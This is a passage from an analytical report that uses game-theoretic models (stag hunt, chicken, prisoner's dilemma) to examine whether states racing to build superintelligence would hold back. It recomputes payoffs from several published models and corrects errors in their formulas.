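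That reply works in a stag hunt. With risks of 8% and 12%, a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, so a visible decision to hold back can persuade the rival to follow. In chicken, the same decision can encourage the rival to race. With risks of 4% and 15%, a country that is sure its rival will hold back gains 8 by racing.

Intelligence that a rival has secretly begun to race gives a country a reason to race in a stag hunt but to hold back in chicken. Verification alone can therefore sustain mutual restraint in a stag hunt, but in chicken a country that could verify its rival's restraint would be tempted to exploit it by racing. An agreement in chicken would also need a penalty of more than 8 for racing alone, just as it would in the prisoner's dilemma with the same lone-racing risk.

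### Whether losing is as bad as catastrophe

Yielding makes sense only to a country that would rather lose the race than suffer the catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states put their own survival first and consider being at an adversary's mercy as bad as human extinction. In their example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers these outcomes equally bad builds, because 10% is the smaller risk.

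Suppose a state wants only to maximise its chance of both surviving and finishing first. In RAND's race with q at 0.8 and a lone-racing risk of 10%, a country that yields has a 20% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, or 18% for both. If it races too, its chance of finishing first is 50%, so it does better to race unless the joint-racing risk is above 64%, a haste multiplier of 6.4. Chicken is still possible in principle, but a government with these preferences would yield only if it expected the second racer to add a very large amount of danger.

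Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their model, if both states show restraint, neither builds superintelligence and neither loses. They write that if one state defects, the other does better to defect too, which fits the assumption that being dominated is already the worst outcome.

Their payoff table does not quite match the stag hunt described in the text. It gives 10 to each player if both cooperate, 1 to each if both defect, and 2 and 0 if only one cooperates. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, the table gives the 2 to the lone cooperator, who would get only 1 by defecting, and this makes the game harmony. The table probably swaps the 2 and the 0, since giving the 2 to the defector produces a stag hunt.

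Other people rank the outcomes differently. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity if the first atomic test could burn up the atmosphere. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's domination, and give this as one reason they are uncertain about racing against a rival that is certain to race. A government that agreed with Compton would have a very low break-even risk. It would yield to a racer and probably wouldn't start a race itself, so two such governments would be in harmony unless they thought a lone race almost perfectly safe. Chicken arises between governments with intermediate break-even risks, which think a lone race is worth the risk but a joint race is not.

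### How often both would race

In the example with risks of 4% and 15%, the two equilibria with a single racer each carry a 4% risk of catastrophe. The racer gets 68 and the country that yields gets 20, so each country would much prefer to be the racer, but the payoffs don't determine which one will be.

In the third equilibrium, each country races with probability x, set so that racing and holding back give its rival the same average payoff. A country that races gets 68 if its rival holds back and 0 if both race, which averages 68(1 − x). A country that holds back gets 60 if its rival does too and 20 if its rival races, which averages 60(1 − x) + 20x. The two averages are equal when 8(1 − x) = 20x, so x is 8/28, or about 29%.

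Even if a government does not choose at random, the probability can represent its rival's uncertainty about what it will do, since the decision depends on private matters such as a leader's tolerance for risk or confidence in the country's safety researchers. A country does better to race if it thinks its rival is less than 29% likely to race, and to hold back if it thinks the chance is higher.

If the countries choose independently, the possible results are:

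| Result | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 51.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly one races | 40.8% | 4% | 1.6% |
| Both race | 8.2% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.9% |

The total is about 2.9%, well below the 15% under mutual racing and also below the 4% in an equilibrium where one country always races. Each country's expected payoff is 48.6, compared with 60 under mutual restraint.

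In general, each country races with probability (t − p1)/(p2 − 2p1), and the total risk is (t² − p1²)/(p2 − 2p1). Both formulas are valid only in the range where the game is chicken.

When each country races only some of the time, a more dangerous joint race makes catastrophe less likely. If p2 rises from 15% to 30%, each country races only 9% of the time and the total risk falls to about 0.9%. When p2 is 8%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and the total risk is 8%. Raising p2 from 8% to 15% would cut that risk by almost two-thirds.

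This happens only if both governments know how dangerous a joint race is. If the true risk is 15% but both believe it is 8%, both race and face the 15% risk. Better knowledge of the joint-racing risk would then be very valuable, even if nobody found a way to reduce that risk.

The 2.9% also assumes that the countries choose independently, but in practice their choices may be linked. The same technical breakthrough could persuade both to race, or the same accident could frighten both into holding back. If each still raced 29% of the time but always in the same years as the other, both would race 29% of the time instead of 8%, and the total risk would be 4.3%. Governments that understood this pattern would not keep to it, because each would want to do the opposite of the other, but governments reacting separately to the same news might not realise how closely their decisions matched.

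Linked choices can also reduce the risk, if the link keeps the countries from racing at the same time. A mediator could draw lots and privately tell each country whether to race or hold back. Suppose the mediator tells both to hold back five times in nine, only the first to race two times in nine, and only the second to race two times in nine. Neither country can gain by disobeying (game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium), and the total risk falls to about 1.8%. No draw that both countries would obey lowers it further. But the arrangement depends on secrecy, because a country that learned its rival had also been told to hold back would race.

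## Models in which restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence

In RAND's model, countries that hold back still develop AI, so one finishes first and the other second. Under an agreement not to build superintelligence, neither would finish. The payoff for mutual restraint, R, would then be the value of the status quo, and racing would be worthwhile only if its benefits outweighed the full risk of building superintelligence, including the risk that remains even with careful development.

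The game can change if mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, rather than that both countries build it carefully. Suppose, as before, that A is 100, B is 20 and q is 0.8, and that a catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 200, with a risk of 10% under careful development and 18% under hasty development. Racing alone is then worth 84 − 36 = 48, P is 24 and S is 0, whichever form restraint takes. If restraint means careful development, R is 60 − 20 = 40, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it means that nobody builds, and each country values that at 60, R is 60 and the game is a stag hunt. Two governments that could not keep an agreement to develop carefully might therefore be able to keep a ban. (This comparison is this report's own calculation from RAND's payoffs.) The result depends on the figure of 60, and a country that valued the status quo at less than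 48 would still race.

### A lone builder who always wins

The philosophy PhD student Vaughn Papenhausen models a ban of this kind in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it, that side loses control with probability p, and both sides get Doom. Otherwise the builder gets Win and its rival gets Lose. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the probability of losing control is still p.

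Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's alignment matters. The winner also gains exactly what the loser gives up, so Lose is −Win. Writing |Doom| for the size of the loss in a catastrophe, the payoffs are:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)Win − p|Doom|
- S = −(1 − p)Win − p|Doom|
- P = −p|Doom|

Racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile when T falls to 0, which happens at p = 1/(1 + |Doom|/Win). If doom is as bad as winning is good, the crossing is at 50%. It is at 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and at 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. With Win at 10 and Doom at −90, the payoffs on either side of the 10% crossing are:

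| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| T (builds alone) | 5 | −10 |
| R (nobody builds) | 0 | 0 |
| P (both build) | −4.5 | −18 |
| S (rival builds alone) | −14 | −26 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people who fear superintelligence think that building it and "firing" it are the same act. A state that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival succeeds, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Papenhausen answers that 50% is the right figure only if the loss from doom is no larger than the gain from winning. In this model, a state holds back because of the danger from its own system, whether or not its rival could retaliate.

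Papenhausen calls a ratio of 9 conservative and 99 plausible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%, and the post concludes that cooperation with China should be possible on the lab leaders' own estimates. That conclusion also depends on their ratio, and a person can believe in a 10% risk while valuing victory very highly. One commenter on the post objected that winning could be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner might use the resources of the whole reachable universe to pursue its own values. The crossing would then be at 50% or higher.

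### Why the cost of losing drops out

Lose does not appear in the formula for the crossing, although Aschenbrenner and Ash both stress how terrible it would be to lose the race. The formula compares building alone with nobody building, and no country loses to a rival in either case. In RAND's model the value of second place does matter, because a country that races alone still has some chance of finishing second and two restrained countries are still competing.

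The cost of losing the race matters again when a state doubts that its rival will hold back. At p = 20%, a state with the table's payoffs does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing costs 50 instead of 10, the game is still a stag hunt, but that threshold rises to 71%. (Both thresholds are derived here.) Ash's fear of a secret project is therefore a good reason to want strong verification, even though it does not make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Papenhausen agrees that verification and assurance are the hard part.

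The Lose payoff also affects which game the states are in at very low risk. If it is only −2, perhaps because the rivals share many values, an even chance of winning or losing has an expected payoff of 4. Both states then prefer mutual racing to a ban when p is below about 4%, which makes the game deadlock. A state with a 70% chance of winning has the same preference even if its Lose payoff is the full −10, although its rival doesn't. In both cases the game still becomes a stag hunt at 10%.

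### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

Chicken cannot occur in this model because, as in RAND's, a second builder adds no danger. P is greater than S whenever p is below 100%. At 100% the two are equal, and Papenhausen treats that case as harmony.

A commenter asked about a game in which any use of the technology is disastrous for everyone. Papenhausen replied that harmony matters more if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom. Harmony could then cover the whole upper part of the probability range, starting at a point that depends on how dangerous the loser's AI is.

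The boundary is easy to find if the two systems' failures are independent. Let h be the probability that a misaligned AI causes doom even though an aligned one came first. When both sides build, the risk is p + (1 − p)ph. Yielding to a builder is then best if p is above Win/(h × |Doom|), a formula derived for this report. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for p is 11% when h = 1 and 22% when h = 0.5. At that ratio, yielding is never best if h is below 11%.

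With h = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to 10%, a stag hunt from 10% to 11%, and harmony above that. It is still never chicken, because racing alone stops being worthwhile before yielding to a racing rival becomes worthwhile. This agrees with the more-than-double rule, since independent failures always less than double the risk.

### An agreement that one side may secretly break

Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a state that has already signed an agreement and is tempted to cheat. Their report is about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms built into AI chips that let states verify or enforce limits on how the chips are used. In their model, restraint means keeping to the agreed limits on AI while the present balance of power continues. Racing means secretly breaking those limits, for example by training a forbidden model in a hidden data centre. Once the other side notices,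 it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race follows.

Aarne and Petrie set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of winning the race safely at U. Losing and doom are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if U × (1 − risk) × (the defector's chance of winning) is below 1. In their main example, U is 1.5 and the risk is 10%, a figure they base partly on a survey of machine-learning researchers. Winning the race is then worth 1.35 in expectation, so a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74%. They think verification could detect cheating quickly enough that a cheater would be very unlikely to have such a high chance.

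They also write that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's odds if the risk is above 1/U. The correct cut-off is 1 − 1/U, because a defector that is certain to win the race still gets only U × (1 − risk). The two formulas agree at U = 2 and diverge on either side of it:

| Value of winning (U) | Highest safe chance of winning at 10% risk | Same at 30% risk | Stated cut-off (1/U) | Correct cut-off (1 − 1/U) |
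|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 28% | 36% | 25% | 75% |

The mistake makes cooperation look more fragile than it is when U = 1.5 and more robust than it is when U = 4. With U = 4, a risk of 30% is above the stated cut-off, yet a state would cheat if its chance of winning were above 36%. Even a state whose cheating was noticed at once would gain, because it would still have an even chance of winning. The 74% in the main example does not depend on the cut-off and is correct.

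The value of U therefore matters a great deal, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. They argue that it is near 1 for a state that mostly wants to keep what it has, and between 2 and 10 for one that values each extra unit of territory and resources equally. At U = 10, it would take a risk of 80% to deter a state with an even chance of winning. By choosing 1.5, they in effect assume that governments care much more about security than expansion. That assumption may fit some governments, but the paper's conclusion depends heavily on it.

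Stricter technology does not always make the agreement safer. If the chips only report violations, the other side still has unrestricted computing power and can respond quickly, which keeps the defector's chance of winning near 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, cheating is harder, but a state that gets around the enforcement races against rivals whose chips are still restricted. Its chance of winning could be well above 74%.

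A state that is ahead before the agreement begins may also refuse to sign. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, U is 1.5 and the risk is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and the agreement is worth only 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the other side could offer concessions, which in this example would have to be worth more than 0.08 to the leader.

### Why this model has no chicken either

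In Aarne and Petrie's model, too, a second racer adds no danger. They also assume that a betrayed state always joins the race, so a state cannot choose to yield to a rival that races.

Raising the risk of catastrophe when both states race would not be enough to turn the game into chicken, because losing is worth no more than catastrophe. A state that yields and is certain to lose gets 0, so it cannot do worse by joining a race that might end in catastrophe.

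Aarne and Petrie doubt that real states consider losing as bad as being destroyed by AI, since most would probably rather be conquered by humans. They note that cheating is more tempting when defeat is less terrible. If losing were worth 0.5, the highest safe chance of winning in their main example would fall from 74% to 61%. But a less terrible defeat also makes yielding more bearable, which chicken requires.

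They also find it unrealistic that, in the model, a high enough risk deters even a state with an overwhelming lead. In practice, such a state could use part of its lead to work on safety, which would lower the risk until racing was attractive again. A lone race would then be safer than a close one, so the haste multiplier, k, would be above 1. If the difference were large enough, and losing were better than doom, the game could be chicken.

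### What the status quo is worth

The more-than-double rule assumed that mutual restraint is worth as much as an even chance at first or second place. That is true in RAND's model, where restrained countries still compete on equal terms, and in Papenhausen's, where an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount is worth 0. A ban can be worth more or less than that even chance. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the status quo is worth 1 and an even chance of winning is worth only 0.75. The two would be equal at U = 2, and at higher values of U both sides would rather race than keep the agreement if the risk were low enough.

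The rest of this argument is this report's own derivation. V is the value of a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and the other values are those of the running example, with A at 100, B at 20, q at 0.8 and D at 400. If one country races, the country that held back starts a slow, careful project, which has a 20% chance of finishing first. Racing alone is therefore worth 84 − 400p1. This is better than nobody building if p1 is below (84 − V)/400, which is 6% when V is 60 and 9% when V is 48.

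The value of the status quo has no effect on the choice between joining a race and yielding, because the status quo has already ended by then. Yielding is still best only if the second racer adds more than 6 percentage points of risk. Chicken therefore requires p1 to be below the new limit and p2 − p1 to be above the old one:

| Value of nobody building (V) | Racing alone is worthwhile if p1 is below | Chicken requires k above |
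|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3% | 3 |
| 60 | 6% | 2 |
| 48 | 9% | 1.67 |
| 24 | 15% | 1.4 |

Suppose the risk is 8% when one country races alone and 15% when both race, so that k is just under 1.9, and the payoffs are T = 52, S = 4 and P = 0. With the same technology, the game can still change with the value of the status quo. If the status quo is worth 60, the game is harmony and a ban needs no enforcement. If it is worth 48, the game is chicken, and each country wants to race before the other does.

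Two independent projects can now be enough to make the race a game of chicken. With V at 48, this happens when each project has a risk of catastrophe between about 6.4% and 9%. But if the second racer adds no danger, as in the models of RAND and Papenhausen, joining the race is still the best reply, even when the status quo is very bad.

A government that already leads in wealth and military power may value the status quo highly, since it has much to lose from a gamble on dominance, but someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing would put V low. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive now are considered. When a commenter raised life extension,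 Papenhausen replied that government decision-makers do not take it into account, though the heads of AI companies might.

A cure for ageing might benefit the loser of the race almost as much as the winner, which would raise B as well as lower V. Suppose first and second place are both worth 60 and the status quo is worth 48, with a risk of 2% if one country builds and 4% if both do. Each country then gets 52 if only one builds, 48 if neither does and 44 if both do. As in chicken, each country does best to build only if the other does not. But the country that holds back does as well as the one that builds, so the two have no reason to fight over which of them builds.

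## Roussel and colleagues' model: unequal rivals and a risk set by the winner

In most of the examples so far, the two rivals are equally likely to finish first. In practice one side is usually ahead, and it may have different reasons to race than the side behind. Edward Roussel of KU Leuven in Belgium and six colleagues model a race between unequal rivals in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which appeared in May 2026.

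Each state chooses once whether to pause or race. If the state that finishes first paused, its superintelligence is safe. If it raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. The loser's choice does not affect the risk, because the race ends as soon as one side has superintelligence.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state (A = 1), and a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1 (B). When B is 0, the winner takes everything. A loss of control destroys the prize and leaves both states with −D. If B is 0 and D is 2, the catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as a safe win is above it. (Roussel and colleagues write C for D, and W for the winner's advantage, A − B.)

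Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but two states that pause still compete, and one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence. Restraint therefore means developing superintelligence carefully, as in RAND's model, rather than not building it.

### Equal rivals

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of finishing first is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is "technological uncertainty". σ measures how hard it is to predict which side will build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always builds it.

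A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of finishing first by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1 and 2.1 when σ is 0.2. Equal rivals start at odds of 1 to 1, so a lone racer's chance of finishing first (q) is 82% in the first case and 68% in the second.

A state whose rival pauses can win the first-mover gain, G, by racing. But if it wins and then loses control, it forfeits the prize, A, and also suffers D. The chance of this is the lone-racing risk, p1, which is 15% of q. Racing stops being worthwhile when

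p1 × (A + D) > G.

If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses may still finish first, and then nobody loses control. By racing too, it gives up the safety of those wins, and the risk rises from p1 to p2, which is the full 15%. It also collects G only if there is no catastrophe. Pausing is therefore the better reply when

(p2 − p1) × (A + D) > (1 − p2) × G.

Both conditions are Roussel and colleagues' own, rewritten in the notation of the earlier models. With σ at 0.1 and B at 0, G is 0.32 and p1 is 12.3%. The first condition then holds when D is above 1.59 and the second when D is above 8.86. These are the payoffs in each range:

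| | D = 1 | D = 4 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (races alone) | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| R (both pause) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P (both race) | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| S (pauses alone) | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

Both limits fall if racing gives a smaller advantage or if second place is worth more:

| σ | Second place (B) | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
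|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | D below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 0 | D below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | D below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |

Papenhausen measures gains and losses from the status quo, so the paper's estimate that doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good corresponds to a D of 4 on this scale. With σ at 0.1 and B at 0, the game is then a stag hunt. Papenhausen's higher ratio of 99 corresponds to a D of 49, which makes the game harmony.

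The 15% risk in the model also determines how much speed a racer gains, so the effect of doubling it to 30% depends on the cause. If racers cut more corners, they also go faster, and the stag hunt runs from 0.58 to 21.3, which moves harmony further away. If the technology is more dangerous than expected and racers gain no extra speed, the stag hunt runs from 0.29 to 3.06, which brings harmony closer.

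### The trust dilemma

Roussel and colleagues build on Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma (stag hunt). Katzke and Futerman start from the usual case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that the same assumption makes a race more dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A decisive advantage would also probably require AI to improve very quickly, leaving little time to work out how to control it. And the few people in charge of the system could overpower their domestic opponents, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

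Katzke and Futerman think verification can be far from perfect and still work, because a state needs less trust in its rival as mutual racing becomes worse compared with mutual restraint. They call the level of trust needed a critical probability. They also think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres.

Katzke and Futerman don't calculate the critical probability, but their numbers imply two very different values (derived here). Once the swapped payoffs in their table are corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. But in their example of a United States close to superintelligence, building it has a 90% chance of ending well, so the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too.

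In that example, a state needs as much trust in its rival as it has in its own project. The danger of war is therefore important to their argument, because it lowers the trust required. If the project also had a 30% chance of provoking a ruinous war, its chance of ending well would be 63%, and the United States would need only that much trust in China.

The weakest point of the argument is the value it gives to winning. If only survival counts, a safe victory is no better than mutual restraint, and even a small risk deters a state that trusts its rival. But if a safe victory is worth over 11% more than mutual restraint, a 10% risk does not deter a state that is sure of winning, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

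A state could value victory that highly without wanting to conquer anyone, because an agreement might break down later and a decisive advantage would remove the threat permanently. Katzke and Futerman's best answer is that the risks of war and tyranny add to the risk of losing control. If the total were 40%, victory would have to be worth 67% more than restraint.

Which game the states are in also depends on what restraint means. Katzke and Futerman consider defeat and catastrophe equally bad, which in Roussel and colleagues' model means that B and D are both 0. Equal rivals are then in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50% to 69%. But in Katzke and Futerman's version of restraint, nobody builds superintelligence and nobody loses. If each state values that outcome at more than 0.69, the game is a stag hunt even when D is 0.

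### When one side leads

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, which occurs only between unequal rivals, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Preemption and Safe Harmony match the findings of an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, and the other two are new.

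The size of the lead determines which worlds are possible. With σ at 0.1 and B at 0, their formulas give these ranges of D:

| Leader's chance if both do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 70% | below 2.63 | 2.63 to 4.92 | never | above 4.92 |
| 90% | below 0.97 | never | 0.97 to 3.66 | above 3.66 |

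By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, Preemption is possible at higher values of D when one state has a moderate lead than when the rivals are level, although they write that it dominates when the rivals are nearly level. A laggard with a 30% chance of winning is more tempted to race than an equal rival, and the leader is not far enough ahead to ignore it. The range of D is widest when the leader's chance is about 79%, where both states race at any D below 3.1.

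Preemption also includes cases that are not prisoner's dilemmas. With a 90% leader and a D of 0.5, the laggard races whatever the leader does. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but because the laggard won't, both race.

In the Subversion range, suppose the leader has a 90% chance and D is 2. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
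| **Leader pauses** | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.18 |
| **Leader races** | 0.54, −0.27 | 0.47, −0.22 |

The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does. If the laggard pauses, racing would raise the leader's chance of winning only from 90% to 98%, and would bring a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. If the laggard races, racing too would bring the leader's chance of winning back up from 67% to 90%, but would raise the total risk from 5% to 15%.

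The laggard races in both cases. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. For the laggard, that gain outweighs the 5% risk that racing creates. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a similar tendency among players who are behind.

One side races and the other yields, as in chicken, but the roles in Subversion are fixed, whereas in chicken either side could yield. If the leader committed to racing, the laggard would still race, because its payoff would be −0.22 from racing and −0.27 from yielding.

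The leader would do better to make losing less bad (derived here). Racing raises the laggard's payoff by 0.08 and lowers the leader's by 0.33, so both could gain from a deal to pause if the leader can compensate the laggard. If second place were worth more than about 0.36, the laggard would want to pause too, and the leader still would.

### Why chicken cannot arise

The same example shows why the more-than-double rule, which assumed equal rivals, must be applied carefully when one side leads. If only the laggard is racing, the risk is 5%, and it triples when the leader joins in. If only the leader is racing, the risk is 14.6%, and the laggard adds almost nothing by joining. The game is still not chicken, because whatever the other side does, the leader prefers to hold back and the laggard prefers to race.

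Chicken needs states that would race if their rival held back but hold back if their rival raced, and this model has none as long as D is zero or more (derived here). For equal rivals, the first racer adds 15% of q to the risk, and the second adds 15% of 1 − q, which is always less because q is above one-half. The second racer's gain is also slightly smaller, at 85% of G, so chicken would require q to be below about 0.54. But G would then be at most 0.04, while a lone racer would lose at least 0.075 from the risk to the prize alone, so racing alone would not be worthwhile even if D were 0.

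Unequal chances of winning cannot reverse the order of a state's two limits on 1 + D. In the formulas, both limits are proportional to the rival's chance of winning, so a lead changes them by the same factor. The argument also works for racing risks other than 15%.

Chicken does not appear in this model because a racer's own risk is the same whether or not its rival races. It could appear if competition made each racer more careless. For equal rivals with σ at 0.1, B at 0 and D at 1, this would happen if a second racer raised each side's risk from 15% to more than about 29%.

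### What the model leaves out

Roussel and colleagues list several limitations, including the assumption that the race stops when one side has superintelligence. The loser might still build its own. If both systems were eventually deployed and their failures were independent, the risk would be 15% if one state had raced and about 28% if both had. Because 28% is less than double 15%, this change alone would not produce chicken between equal rivals.

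They also acknowledge that states would make a series of choices. Fudenberg and Koh model such a series. In the equilibrium where the leader waits for safety research, the firm that is behind always races, as in Subversion. But if the laggard catches up while both firms are close enough to the safe level, both pause. The laggard's race could therefore be temporary, although the leader would lose its lead by pausing.

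Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limitations of their model. They expect that more competitors would make pausing harder to sustain, and that uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier. They suggest that a third option, continuing development with more safety work, might be best in some circumstances. They also note that a policy that serves a country in the long run may not help the party in power win elections.

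### Whether states see the danger as growing

States act on the harm they expect from AI, and Roussel and colleagues argue that they are coming to expect more. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. They also cite government action, such as Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to being in states' interests than people commonly assume. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a later essay from the team's group at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers have not crossed the threshold.

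This evidence shows that concern has grown, but we can infer little about D from it. D is the severity of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, and someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence is very powerful may raise their estimates of both the severity and the value. Polls about whether AI threatens humanity also mix severity with probability, which the model fixes at 15%. Even a real increase in D might not change the game. For two states at parity, with σ at 0.1 and B at 0, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma when D rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

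The government actions they cite also date from 2023 and 2024. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning of the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. They also report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter calling for an international effort to make a slowdown possible.

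President Trump replied the day after Amodei's call that critics were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Two weeks later, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quoted him saying that the United States should not cooperate with China on AI because "we're leading by a lot". Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was divided and inactive.

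Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. (Dung is one of Roussel's co-authors.) They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. But they see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. If it isn't, the positions are almost the reverse of those in Subversion, with the leader determined to race and the laggard apparently holding back.

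Trump treats a large lead as a reason to keep going, but in the model it is a reason to pause, because a state already likely to win gains little from haste. His position could still fit the model if he thinks the risk is much lower than 15%. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning, D is 2, and haste brings the same speed as before. The leader should then race only if it estimates the risk of losing control at below about 10% (derived here) when the laggard is racing, or below about 3% when the laggard is holding back.

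## Models in which racers choose how much safety to give up

Roussel and colleagues give every racer the same 15% risk of losing control. But a real developer can choose how many safety tests to skip, and each skipped test may let it release its system a little sooner. This is the safety–speed tradeoff. How much safety a developer gives up depends on how close its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them.

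### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk. The losers' safety levels make no difference because they never finish. Restraint in this model means competing with a safety level of 1.

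A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as on ill will. If a catastrophe destroys the prize, enmity in the notation of the earlier models is (A − B)/(A + D) (derived here). With A at 100, B at 20 and D at 400, enmity is only 0.16.

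Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, which measures how much capability matters. If μ is 10, a team that abandons all safety work adds only 1 to its score, which rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, the team that takes the most risk nearly always wins.

Suppose two teams are at full enmity, μ is 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same safety, s, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises that chance to about 51%. Winning is worth s more than losing, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.01s. But in the 50% of cases where the team would have won without the cut, it is now one point less likely to succeed, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 1/2, so both teams choose that level of safety. The probability of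 disaster is then 50%, although full safety on both sides would give them the same chance of winning with no risk.

With n teams, each chooses a safety of μ/(n × enmity), up to 1. If μ is 1, five teams at full enmity would run a risk of 80%, while two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would choose full safety.

### What teams know about each other

Now suppose both teams know that the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the laggard 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the laggard could win with a safety just below 0.7, so the leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile. At full enmity, that happens at a safety of 0.3, because the laggard could then win only by giving up all safety, which would make disaster certain. The leader therefore wins at a safety of 0.3, which carries a 70% risk of disaster.

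More generally, if the leader's safety is s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety below s − lead. Overtaking is worth at most s − lead to the laggard, and yielding is worth (1 − enmity) × s. Yielding is therefore at least as good if s is at most lead / enmity, so the leader chooses a safety of lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, which leaves a risk of 40%.

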